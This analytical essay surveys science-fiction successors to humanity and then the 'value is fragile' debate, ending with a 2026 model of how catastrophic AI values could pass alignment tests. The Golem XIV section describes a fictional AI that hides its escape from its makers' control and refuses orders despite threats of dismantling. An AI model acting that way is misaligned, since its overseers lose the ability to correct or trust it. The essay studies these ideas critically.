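Five years later, Sturgeon imagined a group mind on a much larger scale. He expanded his story *To Marry Medusa*, which *Galaxy* ran in August 1958, into the novel *The Cosmic Rape*. Medusa is an alien mind that spans galaxies and grows by absorbing other species. It first takes hold on Earth when a drunk named Gurlick eats a piece of discarded hamburger containing one of its spores.

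Every intelligent species Medusa has met was already a group mind, so it can't make sense of people who think separately. It assumes they were once joined and somehow split up. It has to join human minds before it can absorb them, and it succeeds in joining them.

This turns out to be a mistake. The joined humans keep their different characters and skills, and they use them together against the invading Medusa. When Medusa absorbs humanity, it absorbs all these distinct people, and they give it individuality of its own.

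In *Childhood's End* the smaller party to the merger disappears into the larger one, but here Sturgeon makes the influence run the other way. He has to assume that individuality is strong enough to spread through a mind vastly bigger than humanity, although going by size alone, one would expect the bigger mind to absorb the smaller. Sturgeon answers that Medusa lacks something every human has, and that people who think for themselves, once joined, can do things it has never had to face. That is possible, though he has the invader do the hard work of joining them.

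The second title refers openly to the lack of consent. Medusa joins humans together without their agreement, and they might object even if they liked the result. Neither Medusa nor the countless species it contains agree to become more like humans. Most readers will readily excuse this because Medusa started it, but the joined humans still change another mind profoundly without its permission, and like Karellen, they are sure that the change is for the better.

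### Man keeps a reserve

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction contrasts Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974) with Robert A. Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959), in which human individualists and an alien hive are bound to fight for survival. Haldeman, who had served in Vietnam, suggested that people might gain much by making peace with the aliens.

His hero, William Mandella, is a soldier in a war against aliens called Taurans. He travels to his battles at nearly the speed of light, so he ages only a few years while more than a thousand pass at home. He and another soldier, Marygay Potter, fall in love, but the army sends them to different battles, which will separate them by centuries.

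When Mandella returns for the last time, the war has been over for many years. He learns this from a member of Man, a group of billions of clones who share one consciousness. The Taurans are clones by nature, and they and the old humans couldn't understand each other. Once Man existed, it could talk with the Taurans, and it soon learned that they had never meant to start a war.

The merger therefore brings a benefit that anyone can appreciate, clone or not, because it stops a pointless war. But Mandella has to take the rest on trust. When he asks what made the understanding possible, he learns that the explanation makes sense only to a clone. Haldeman also assumes that peace required a group mind, and that two separate species could not have achieved it with enough patience, which is not obvious.

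Man has set aside several planets where people still have children in the old way, in case cloning turns out to be a mistake. None of the other heirs in these four novels keeps a way to reverse its change. After the Overmind absorbs the children, for example, there is no Earth for them to return to.

The arrangement is weak because Man itself decides whether Man has made a mistake. A group mind that was going wrong might be the last to notice, and the people in reserve, who live on their planets by its permission, have no power to overrule it. Man doubted itself enough to set up the reserve, but for the reserve to be a real safeguard, Haldeman has to assume that a mind of billions, with nobody inside it to disagree, will keep doubting itself and recognise its error in time.

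Marygay has left Mandella a note saying that she is waiting for him on one of these planets, Middle Finger. She and some other veterans pooled their money and bought a warship, which they fly out and back at close to the speed of light, so she ages only about a month every ten years. She writes that she never found anybody else and doesn't want anybody else. Man has billions of interchangeable bodies and might find her attachment to one person hard to understand.

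The novel ends with an item from Middle Finger's local newspaper. Marygay has had a baby boy, who weighs 3.1 kilos, and his parents haven't named him yet.

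## Heirs with unknowable goals, or with none

In *The Forever War*, Mandella can't follow how the group mind made peace, but he can see that the war is over. Other writers imagined heirs whose aims nobody could explain to a human, and heirs that may have no aims. Both kinds baffle the people who meet them, so the two are easy to confuse.

A cat has the same difficulty. Suppose its owner is filling in forms so that she can take it with her when she moves abroad, while her lodger sorts bottle caps by shade and a curtain stirs in a draught. The cat cannot make sense of the forms, the sorting or the moving curtain.

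The owner's goals are *too rich* for the cat to follow, but they include the cat's future, so the cat would find something to care about in them if somebody could explain them. The lodger's goal is *merely alien*, because even a cat that understood bottle caps perfectly would have no reason to want them in order. The curtain has *no goal*, and the draught fully explains its movement.

Readers who meet an incomprehensible heir tend to think of the owner first. The stories give them surprisingly little reason to.

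### The Star-Child has not decided

In Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), unseen beings improve the mind of a starving ape-man, and his descendants become human. Millions of years later the astronaut David Bowman reaches Saturn, where the same beings' machinery remakes him as the Star-Child, a baby with immense powers. He returns to Earth and sets off the nuclear weapons orbiting it because "he preferred a cleaner sky". The novel ends with him master of the world and unsure what to do next, but confident that "he would think of something".

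Clarke's detailed accounts of future machinery let readers enjoy understanding how things work, while his higher beings offer what Huntington calls "the excitement of obscurity". Most of *2001* provides the first pleasure, until Bowman leaves the spaceship behind. Huntington also points out that Bowman doesn't earn his new state. In Clarke's scheme, whatever apes or people achieve by themselves only qualifies them for the next gift from higher beings.

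The only motive Clarke gives for destroying the bombs is a taste for tidiness, though the act looks like a good sign and most people would welcome it. The explosions light up half the globe. Clarke wrote a few years later that he had meant them to be harmless but was no longer sure.

Earlier in the novel, Clarke says almost the same thing about the ape-man Moon-Watcher, who has just killed a rival with a weapon. He too was master of the world and would think of something. His descendants built both Bowman's spaceship and the bombs, so the comparison could support nearly any forecast of what Bowman will do. Bowman's concerns may also have survived the change, as some of Fowler's did on Jupiter.

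The Star-Child has not made any plans yet, so they can't be too complex for anyone to follow. Clarke leaves each reader free to imagine a plan they like, and a reader who finds the last line hopeful is admiring that imagined plan. If Clarke had given the Star-Child an arbitrary goal, such as sorting the continents by colour, the line would be horrifying, and even a sensible plan would have disappointed some readers.

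### A strategist that lost interest

The heir in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (first part 1973, full version 1981), by contrast, explains itself at great length. *Imaginary Magnitude* presents the work as a book from 2047, with a scientist's foreword, a hostile introduction by a retired general, and a list of rules for visitors.

The Pentagon wants a computer that can plan American strategy better than any general. Its builders make obedience to the President, the Constitution and the national interest part of its structure, much as evolution built the sexual urge into people, rather than teaching it ethics the way people learn it. They do this so that it can't simply change its mind. The White House ridicules Professor Eldon Patch for warning that a sufficiently intelligent computer might cross an "axiological threshold", beyond which it could question every value its makers had given it.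 If it couldn't disobey directly, he warns, it would find an indirect way to do so.

Golem XII measures a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him. Its replacement, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or in America's place in the world, and keeps to this position when people threaten to dismantle it. A more powerful machine called Honest Annie takes nine months of lessons and then stops answering anyone. The United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", called luminal because they compute with light. The Pentagon lends Golem XIV and Honest Annie to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem gives lectures.

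Golem told nobody that it was slipping out of its makers' control. When a congressional committee raises the matter, Golem replies that Daedalus didn't tell King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax either. Irving Creve, who wrote the foreword, thinks trying to enslave Golem was far worse than its deception. The general reasonably answers that anyone who built such a thing without trying to control it would have been a madman.

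### What Golem tells its makers

Golem begins with evolution, which it describes in three laws.

1. "The meaning of the transmitter is the transmission." A living body exists to pass on the genetic code, and nature lets through anything that manages it, whether a whale or a moth.
2. Species come from a "mistaken mistake". Bodies are faulty because they die, and the code is faulty because it doesn't copy itself perfectly. If the first cells had copied it without error, they would still have the planet to themselves.
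3. What evolution builds is less perfect than the code that builds it. An alga lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle has to eat mice that eat plants. Larger bodies could get by with cruder engineering as long as they reproduced.

Lem.pl's *The Selfish Gene* (2015), a page on the official Lem website, notes that Lem published this view of organisms as tools of the code a few years before Richard Dawkins's book of the same name. The third law is more doubtful. Golem says it is judging evolution by evolution's own best work, but that standard ranks living things by how efficiently they use energy and ignores the many abilities an eagle has and an alga lacks.

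In Golem's account, human reason first served the genetic code by keeping an unwieldy body in order. Other animals inherit instructions for nearly everything they must do. People lost many of theirs and had to invent replacements, which they called culture and credited to gods and spirits. These replacements worked until people compared cultures, saw that they had invented them all, and stopped feeling bound by them. Golem therefore regards human values as makeshift substitutes for the missing instructions.

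Golem also thinks that reason has limits a mind can't see from inside. A traveller can walk around the globe forever without reaching an edge, and might conclude that it has no end. In Golem's view, minds go round in circles in the same way, and only a higher mind can notice. Golem includes itself in this, claiming to stand just a few rungs further up. To climb higher, a mind has to pass through a "zone of silence", where its old way of working fails, and it can't know beforehand whether it will come out again.

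People will eventually have to choose between accepting the benefits of higher minds' knowledge without understanding it, like children who never grow up, and remaking themselves so thoroughly that they are no longer human. Golem says that "in casting off man, man will save himself," and predicts that people will remake themselves in such small steps that nobody will mourn very much.

Golem doesn't expect love to survive. It quotes St Paul's line that a person without love is nothing, and cheerfully agrees that the description fits. It doesn't want love, because it sees love as one of the ways evolution makes animals serve the genetic code. It calls altruism a kind of selfishness that extends to creatures like oneself.

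### Checking the lecturer's work

Golem's case against love rests on love's origins. But in its first lecture, Golem asks whether creatures that began as a mistake must accept that their lives have no value, and points out that it began as one too. It adds that bad engineering isn't a moral evil. Both points are good, and they also answer Golem's case against love. Curiosity presumably has equally humble origins, yet Golem keeps it. Creve calls curiosity the only trait Golem shares with people, which makes Golem similar to Stapledon's Great Brains, though Golem has no wish to rule anyone.

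Golem says that it has no use for love, but grants that people need it. The problem is that Golem also recommends that they turn into something more like itself. Lem said he shared many of Golem's opinions about humanity's accidental origin, but he rejected the idea that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant.

Golem also explains, in terms it says would suit a child, why it doesn't rush to help mankind. If it made every atomic weapon useless, people would go back to older weapons. If it banned guns, somebody could release particles that quietly damage an enemy nation's genes, and three or four generations might pass before the nation collapsed. Banning genetic engineering would deprive the world of its cures. Even a blood substitute that saved millions of heart patients might let an enemy poison them by remote control. Golem would eventually have to ban science, so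 it concludes that people can be saved only by changing them.

The argument shows that no ban would bring eternal peace, but not that removing nuclear weapons would be pointless, since a war with rifles generally kills fewer people than one with hydrogen bombs.

This is one of the few places where Golem's listeners can follow the whole argument, and it isn't very good. Golem might reply that it was talking to a child and left out the real reasons. That could be true, but then its listeners can't tell whether it is simplifying or has made a mistake.

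Golem picks out unknown young scientists and accurately predicts what they will achieve. This is good evidence that Golem is clever, but it doesn't show whether its goals are worthwhile. The people who know Golem best can't even agree on whether it is interested in them. Dr. Popp, who writes the afterword, thinks it isn't, because it has nothing to learn from people. Creve, who is fond of Golem and knows how little it thinks of his fondness, is sure that it is interested.

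Finally Golem falls silent. Creve had given it a list of yes-or-no questions about the world, but the part of the book that should have held the answers is missing. Golem may have gone on to thoughts that no human language can express, lost interest in its audience, or broken down. Golem itself says that Golem XIII got stuck in a zone of silence and disintegrated, which the engineers attributed to a "schizophrenic defect". Someone waiting in the lecture hall could not tell from the silence whether Golem had risen out of reach or stopped working.

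Golem says that people listening for signals from other stars credit the senders with "all the virtues which you yourselves most lack", a remark its admirers could have applied to their own view of Golem.

### Winning without understanding anything

Nine years before Golem's first lecture, Lem wrote about machines that fit its first law much better than people do. In *The Invincible* (1964), a heavily armed spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to look for a sister ship that has stopped answering. Its crew find that clouds of tiny metal "flies" control the land.

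In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, Hayles describes the explanation proposed by Dr. Lauda, one of the scientists.

1. Millions of years ago, a ship from another star system came down on Regis III. The living crew died, but their automata survived and could build more of their own kind.
2. The new machines weren't all alike. Those that found energy and escaped destruction left more copies, and no engineer remained to decide what counted as an improvement.
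3. The automata fought the native life and one another. The successful ones ran on sunlight.
4. A smaller machine needs less energy, so the machines shrank. A powerful brain became a luxury that few could afford.
5. A single fly can do very little, but the flies gather into swarms that produce enormous electromagnetic fields. These overwhelm other machines and wipe the memories of human beings.
6. Nothing on land could beat the swarms, so they stayed.

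To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose a hillside receives enough sunlight to supply 1,000 units of energy a day. That can support ten clever machines using 100 units each, or a thousand flies using one each. If a dust storm cuts the supply to 50, no clever machine can run, but fifty flies can, and they fill the hillside again when the sky clears.

A clever machine might have foreseen the storm and stored some energy. If foresight had saved more energy than it used, the clever machines could have won, as humans more or less did on Earth. On Regis III it evidently didn't. Selection keeps understanding, like armour or legs, only where its benefit outweighs the energy it requires.

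The flies' behaviour still looks intelligent. Hayles compares it with a school of fish dodging a predator, which seems to move with a single purpose although each fish responds only to the four or five nearest to it. Computer models reproduce this with a few lines of code. One could say that the swarm has the goal of survival, even if no fly has a goal, in the sense that a bramble patch has the goal of covering the garden. The swarm follows rules that kept earlier swarms going, and it needn't know what those rules achieve.

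Hayles sees the struggle on Regis III as a contest between human values and those of the flies. The best example is a scene in which the captain, Horpach, lets his first officer, Rohan, decide whether to endanger another man to learn if four missing crewmen are dead. They consider it only because they think every person is irreplaceable and the crew must be able to count on rescue. The flies are nearly identical, and no single fly matters because, in Hayles's words, "only the swarm has evolutionary survival value."

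A trait has survival value if it helps its bearers last longer, as thick fur does in the Arctic, whether or not anyone values it. Horpach and Rohan value their missing men, but nothing on Regis III, including the swarm itself, values the swarm. Selection has filled the land with activity that matters to none of its participants, rather like the future without conscious beings that the philosopher Nick Bostrom later described.

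Hayles also suggests that people may be "mere kindergarteners" among the universe's adult civilisations, and reads the crewmen whom the flies reduce to infancy as a possible metaphor for this. But the flies aren't adults. They reduce men to infancy by erasing their memories, which a blow to the head can also do, so the effect doesn't show that they are more advanced than people. Rohan draws a more careful conclusion after crossing the planet on foot, deciding that "not everything everywhere is for us". That is a good reason to leave Regis III alone, and it would apply equally to something lifeless, such as a glacier.

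### Better weapons, and more factories

In Anatoly Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an inventor starts the same process on purpose. He puts a self-copying metal crab on a desert island, with heaps of metal for it to use, and waits for competition to breed a superior weapon. The crabs multiply and begin to fight. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a large crab eventually notices the valuable metal in the inventor's false teeth and kills him.

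The crab isn't rebelling and has nothing against him. He set up a contest for metal and assumed the winner would also be useful to an army, although nothing in the contest rewarded that. In both stories, selection favored only the ability to get the available resources, which made machines tiny on Regis III and produced a crab big enough to kill a man on the island.

The machines in Dick's *Second Variety* are harder to classify. People built the first ones, small killers called claws, because they were losing a war. The claws became too dangerous for their designers to approach, so the designers left them to manufacture and redesign themselves. Later models include imitations of a wounded soldier and of a small boy with a teddy bear, who asks passing troops whether he can come with them. When they take him into their bunker, he lets in the other machines.

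Unlike the flies, these machines clearly have goals, because they plan and deceive. They know how to arouse pity, but use it only to be let in. The newer models are better only at killing, though one character wonders whether they are "the race to come after man" and calls it evolution, which makes it sound like progress. The people wanted to win a war by killing, and the machines go on killing without that goal.

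By the end of Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the machines are building weapons to use against each other. Major Hendricks, the American officer at the centre of the story, realises this when he sees that one model carries a bomb designed to destroy the others. This makes him feel slightly better. He has recognised a human trait in his successors, though not one that people would have chosen to pass on.

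In Dick's *Autofac* (1955), automatic factories still try to serve the survivors of a devastating war by delivering goods, but the survivors would rather run their own affairs and keep what remains of the planet's raw materials. They provoke the factories into fighting over scarce metal, which seems to work until they discover a factory shooting out seeds, each with the machinery to start a new factory. The story ends with a vision of the seeds spreading through space.

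By this point the old order to supply people has almost lost its meaning, since most places where a seed could land have no people. The new factories might keep making toasters that no one will use, much like the paperclip-making machine in a later thought experiment. Over many generations they might stop making toasters too. A factory that used no metal on consumer goods could launch more seeds than one that did, so its kind would spread faster. Dick doesn't take the story that far, but if he had, the factories, which began as a system for delivering goods, would have ended up like the flies on Regis III.

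### Is it a good sign if nobody understands?

To show how far one mind can be above another, Golem gives the example of a chimpanzee that sees a hermit living on top of a pillar. Nobody could explain to the chimpanzee why he chose such an uncomfortable life. That seems right, but the chimpanzee would be equally puzzled by a man who got stuck on the pillar after climbing it for a bet, or by a statue. Superior minds are probably hard to understand, but mad minds and many things without minds are also hard to understand, and they are far more common.

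Admirers of the Star-Child or the Overmind can object that this test is unfair. If an heir had better goals than ours, we shouldn't expect to understand them, so anyone who insists on understanding will reject every heir above the human level. The objection has some force, because an heir's goals could be good even if we couldn't follow them.

A cat can tell whether it has been fed without understanding its owner's paperwork. Similarly, goals too rich for us to understand would still include some of the things we care about, and we could look for those. The children who join the Overmind do badly on this test because they kill every animal on Earth, and the flies do no better. Golem does a little better, since it answers questions for a time. The Star-Child gets rid of some bombs, but the story ends before it does much else.

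Kind treatment is still only weak evidence, because an heir might look after people for reasons unrelated to their welfare, just as a farmer regularly feeds pigs that have no way of finding out what he plans to do with them.

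## The argument that human value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), thinks there would almost certainly be nothing worthwhile behind a mysterious heir's mystery, though people who admire such heirs tend to assume there is. *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. A *goal system* is whatever determines what the beings in charge try to bring about. Yudkowsky wants it to inherit "metamorals" too, by which he seems to mean the standards people use when they change their minds about right and wrong.

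He would welcome a future very different from the present, in which strange beings enjoy pleasures he can't imagine and pursue objectives he could never follow. But he argues that if human values aren't passed on, nothing so interesting will emerge instead.

### The steps

Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion in the essay. He says that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The steps of the argument, in order, are roughly these.

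1. Human values have many parts, and no short description covers them.
2. They come from a particular evolutionary history, which could have gone differently.
3. Other minds need not share them, however intelligent those minds are.
4. Losing a single part can ruin the whole.
5. So a good future needs an heir that inherits human values in detail.

*Complexity of value*, an explanatory article on the first step, distinguishes it from the third. Even if machines could have any goal, the problem would be easy if what people want were simple enough to write down and give to them.

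The second step relies on the distinction between *terminal values*, which are things wanted for their own sake, and *instrumental values*, which are wanted because they help to get something else. Evolution favoured sex because it led to children, but people want it for its own sake, even when they use birth control. Yudkowsky says much the same about novelty in a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*. Exploring was useful to our ancestors, and we now do it partly because we like it. A species with a different past might have come to like different things.

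For the third step Yudkowsky uses the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. However clever it is, it won't decide that paperclips are a silly thing to want, because the number of paperclips is the only standard it can judge by. He thinks anyone who hopes an heir will improve on human values faces the same problem. Improvement needs a criterion, and as far as he knows, that criterion exists only in human brains.

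Proponents of this argument usually say that a successor with no interest in human values would not simply leave people alone, because anything people care about takes up land, metal and sunlight that the successor would use for its own plans. They therefore expect nothing of worth to survive.

Yudkowsky adds that a lost value won't come back, because nobody will be left who wants it. Stapledon's Great Brains are a partial exception, but only because the one value they had kept happened to lead them to the others, and because they still had live human captives to study.

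### Three futures with one part missing

Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one thing.

The first mind lacks boredom, so it works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. People tolerate some repetition, and nobody wants to get tired of breathing. In his view, they want a steady supply of novelty at a level between very basic things, like breathing, and very general ones, like thinking. Changing only the colour of the pixels in a video game doesn't provide that novelty.

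The second mind wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. Like a person in Nozick's experience machine, it feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when it has done none of these things, except that it produces the feelings itself.

The third mind makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible and admits that consciousness still confuses him.

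In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave a different argument that the future could be empty. He imagined a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today but no conscious beings, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children.

This outcome could happen without anyone choosing it. If human minds ran as programs on computers and competed for work, a mind could save effort by buying a standard module for arithmetic, then one for planning, until little of the individual remained. Some minds would keep doing their own thinking because they enjoyed it, as some people grow their own vegetables, but competitors that charged less would gradually replace them. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the book, warns that artificial minds may not be conscious if consciousness doesn't help them earn wages.

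Yudkowsky's three minds each have the wrong goal, whereas Bostrom's society, much like the flies in Lem's *The Invincible*, needs no overall goal. Bostrom has to assume that the society's work can go on without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it can.

### The books he stopped believing

Yudkowsky's essay is partly a reply to science fiction. He grew up reading books in which narrow-minded villains enslave aliens for not looking human, or enslave AIs because they assume that silicon can't feel. The heroes understand that a mind doesn't have to be like ours to deserve a welcome. Yudkowsky writes that he once believed these books.

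He still hopes for a future full of strange minds and hasn't sided with the villains. He now rejects the lesson that people can therefore leave the future unguided. Some minds unlike ours would be wonderful, but that doesn't mean any mind would be acceptable.

Fiction makes this mistake easy. A writer who wants readers to side with an alien has to give it qualities they care about, such as loyalty, curiosity or a private grief, and a human author chooses human ones. Del Rey's robot Five wins Jorgen over by imagining a beautiful city with people in it. A successor drawn at random from all possible minds wouldn't imagine such a city.

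Yudkowsky thinks broad-minded people make the same selection without noticing. They set aside the values that look obviously human but still assume the rest, so they picture exotic worlds full of interesting activity and seldom an unconscious machine turning every star into paperclips. Only a few of the stories here, such as *The Invincible*, come close to imagining such a machine.

### Would any clever mind get bored?

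Exploration is useful for almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser has to look for iron, better furnaces and better sources of energy, so perhaps every successful mind would develop something like boredom. In that case, the first of Yudkowsky's examples would be very unlikely.

In *In Praise of Boredom*, he replies that exploring because it is useful is different from enjoying it. Suppose a new route to work has a one-in-ten chance of saving a commuter five minutes a trip, and trying it will take about ten extra minutes. The expected saving is half a minute for each remaining trip, so trying the route is worthwhile if more than twenty trips remain. A commuter who cares only about saving time and will retire in fifteen trips should keep to the old route. One who enjoys unfamiliar streets will try the new route anyway, and only this commuter has the human kind of boredom.

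Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to behave like the first commuter on a much larger scale. It would put great effort into research at the start. As discoveries became rarer and smaller, it would shift its effort from research to making paperclips, using the best method it had found over and over.

His critics can answer that something with billions of years ahead of it has a great many trips left. Its research might go on for ages and include mathematics and engineering far more interesting than anything in human history. That seems right, and it would make a paperclip future less dull to read about than he suggests, though there may be no one left to read about it. The maximiser would also explore only what led to paperclips, which probably rules out music. And variety tends to shrink as a player nears perfection. Databases that play chess endgames perfectly often choose moves that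 even strong players can't make sense of.

Another objection is that competition would preserve boredom. Parrots, dogs and people get bored, while spiders and sea urchins seem not to. The animals that get bored mostly have larger brains and longer lives, and have to cope with changing conditions. If humanity's successors went on competing in a changing world, they too would have to keep learning.

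This is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky's examples, in which a single mind controls everything and has no rivals. But, as in *The Invincible*, competition preserves a trait only while it helps its bearers compete. *Superintelligence 18* makes this point about evolution in general: good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new circumstances. Competition also eliminates the conscious beings in Bostrom's society, so it might preserve boredom but leave no one able to feel it.

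### Adding and multiplying

The fourth step, that losing one part can ruin the whole, depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. Their combined value could be the average of the scores or their product.

If an heir completely loses one of ten equal parts of human value and keeps the other nine in full, adding the parts gives 90% of the original value, but multiplying them gives zero.

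An heir might instead get all ten parts slightly wrong, scoring 0.9 on each. Adding the scores again gives 90% of the maximum, but multiplying them gives 0.9^10, or about 35%. If value is the product, an heir can be nearly right about everything and still lose most of what mattered.

An heir that doesn't care about one part of human value will also put that part's resources into the others. Suppose there are ten parts and ten units of resources, and each part yields the square root of what goes into it, so each extra unit adds less than the last. People who care about all ten parts put one unit into each and get a total of 10. The heir puts 10/9 of a unit into each of the nine parts it cares about, and each yields about 1.054, for a total of about 9.49.

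| What the heir does | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps nine parts in full and loses the tenth | 90% | 0 |
| Keeps all ten parts at 0.9 | 90% | about 35% |
| Spends all ten units on nine parts | about 95% | 0 |

If total value is the sum of its parts, the heir can almost make up for the missing one by doing more of the other nine, but if it is their product, doing more of them doesn't help at all.

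Neither adding nor multiplying seems right for every part of human value. Consciousness is plausibly a multiplier, since pleasure, friendship and beauty seem to need someone to experience them. Music seems more like something that adds, since a world without it would be poorer but few people would call it worthless. A mixed rule could average nine ordinary parts and multiply the result by consciousness. A world would then keep about 89% of its value if it lost one ordinary part, but none if it lost consciousness.

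Yudkowsky claims something like the mixed rule. He says that human value has more than one part whose loss alone would destroy everything, but not that every part is like this. The disagreement is then about which parts are essential in this way, as consciousness is. He includes novelty and contact with reality. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would exclude both, and could be content with the mind that replays its best experience forever.

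### Narrow targets

MacAskill (2025) applied the multiplying rule to the long-run future in the essay series *Better Futures*. In one of the essays, written for the research organisation Forethought, he and fellow philosopher Fin Moorhouse ask how many of the futures people might reach would be nearly as good as the best ones.

They define the scale using gambles. The best feasible future counts as 1, and extinction with no worthwhile successor counts as 0. A future counts as 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two. They call any future above 0.5 "mostly great".

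One toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score per factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 that only one in a thousand reaches. In another example, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

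The model would matter little if the factors always turned out well once people were rich and free. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this by describing a "common-sense utopia", with a hundred billion happy people, no war, a restored Earth and very little animal suffering, and looking for what could be wrong with it. Its comforts might depend on vast numbers of digital minds that people own and switch off as they please. Giving those minds the vote might not be safe either, because they would soon outnumber everyone else, and if human values have some special importance, most of what mattered could be lost. Or people might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who never learn or choose anything, which would be either a great success or a great waste, depending on what makes a life go well.

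The inhabitants might not notice any of this. Slavery and the subjugation of women lasted for thousands of years, and the two philosophers point out that it often wasn't obvious, even to the victims, that these practices were wrong.

They also argue that most moral views are "fussy", meaning that few futures count as mostly great. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views that put a ceiling on value can avoid this problem, but many of them are fussy for another reason. If goods and bads count separately and only the goods have a ceiling, a tiny proportion of bad things spread over so many stars can outweigh all the good.

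This differs from Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns a future whose loss nobody would mourn. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean a future that falls far short of the best possible one, as a single perfect Milky Way would fall far short of 20 billion galaxies like it. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of such futures as barren. A world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible and still be radically better than ours and well worth having.

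The toy model also can't represent a future worse than nothing. It multiplies factors that each run from 0 to 1, so the product is never negative, and the model can represent a wasted galaxy but not one full of misery. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this range a major mistake, because the future could easily be worse than nothing.

A narrow target can still be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers aim to make them. This fits Yudkowsky's fifth step quite well, since he thinks that a good future is possible but that somebody has to want it and steer towards it.

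### Values that are nearly right

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted in 2019 that a small error would do so much harm. Yudkowsky's examples leave out something enormous, such as consciousness. People make that sort of mistake when they write a description by hand, as when someone describes a face and forgets to mention nostrils. A program that learns to generate faces from thousands of photographs usually includes them. Its faces may be slightly off, but most of them look like faces, and Grace guessed that values learned from examples would be slightly off in the same harmless way.

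She also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over suddenly and keep its first set of values forever. Many people, companies and political movements already have aims that don't match the general good, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. If AI gains influence gradually, much depends on whether people can correct its values faster than its influence grows.

The comparison with faces supports both sides of the argument. An image generator asked for a typical face produces an ordinary one, but a search through all possible images for the one that a face-recognition program scores highest may produce a meaningless pattern, because the search finds the program's worst errors. An heir that tries to make the world as good as possible by its own standards is doing the same kind of search.

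*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models this danger mathematically. In the model, people rate every possible state of the world, and a machine has its own ratings. If researchers' tests find the two sets of ratings close enough, they let the machine optimise the world. The more power it has, the more likely it makes the states it rates highest. The machine's values are *catastrophic* if, as its power grows without limit, the result is as bad as it could be by human ratings, wherever the world starts and however the machine optimises.

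The simplest example has two trains and two switches at a railway junction. Both trains can go straight, one can turn while the other goes straight, or both can turn and crash.

| Outcome | Human rating | Machine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine rates three of the four outcomes correctly. A common way to model optimisation is to multiply the starting probability of each outcome by e^(k × the machine's rating), where k is the machine's power, and then scale the results so that they add up to 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the average human rating is 0.50 when k is 0 and 0.49 when k is 1. It falls to 0.26 when k is 10 and below 0.01 when k is 50. As a machine with these values becomes more powerful, it goes from doing hardly any damage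 to crashing the trains almost every time.

The first theorem generalises the example to any finite number of states. Suppose that people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. Catastrophic values can then pass the test whenever the researchers allow the machine to be wrong about even one state. Twenty switches have just over a million settings, so the test would have to rule out even one error in a million.

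People are safer when they rate more states as perfect. If they rate M of the N states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall, catastrophic values can pass only when the permitted error is at least (M + 1)/N. With 100 states, 20 of them perfect, that minimum is 21%. The machine would have to overrate the worst state and underrate all 20 perfect ones, because otherwise it might choose one of those instead.

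Another theorem covers worlds that vary continuously, such as a box of atoms that can be in any position. Here the machine passes the test if its ratings seldom differ from human ratings by more than a small amount. However strictly the researchers define "seldom" and "small", some catastrophic set of values will pass. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike of approval to the human ratings at the worst possible state. The test almost never samples the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it and pursue that state.

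The last result comes closest to Yudkowsky's subject, because it treats human value as a combination of parts. This time the machine cares about *every* part that people care about and always wants more of each. It can differ from people only in how much of one part it will give up for another. Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant whose machine cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Every efficient plan trades one off against the other, and the machine may pick the plan that serves the most meals and gives no satisfaction.

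A plan is efficient if improving any part of it would make another part worse. As long as the possible amounts of each part are limited, some machine of this kind can push human value to or below a given level if and only if people rate at least one efficient plan that low.

Here too, the size of the loss depends on the returns. Suppose there is one unit to spend on two parts, and people give double weight to the first while the machine gives double weight to the second. If results grow in proportion to spending, people would put the whole unit into the first part and score 2. The machine would put it all into the second, which scores 1 by human standards, half of what people could have had. If results grow with the square root of spending, the machine divides the unit between the two parts, and people keep 80% of what they could have had.

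These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass a test, not that they are likely to. Cross and colleagues say so, and admit that the spike isn't very natural. They expect that under a strict test, the most natural sets of values would serve people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each set of values, which the model doesn't cover. The theorems refute the hope that a sufficiently strict test would guarantee against catastrophic values, but not Grace's guess, which was about how often training produces them.

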